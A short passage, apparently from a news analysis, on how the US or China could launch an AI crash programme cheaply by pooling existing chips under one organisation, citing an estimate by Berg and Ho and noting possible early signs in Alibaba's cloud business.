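A crash programme might also need very little new state money. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling America's AI chips under one organisation would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power, even if nobody built anything more. The Chinese figure could be higher or lower, but Beijing could order Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to pool their chips, and the treasury would pay little unless it chose to compensate them. The first sign might be that Alibaba's cloud customers could no longer rent chips, followed by a sudden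 fall in its cloud revenue.
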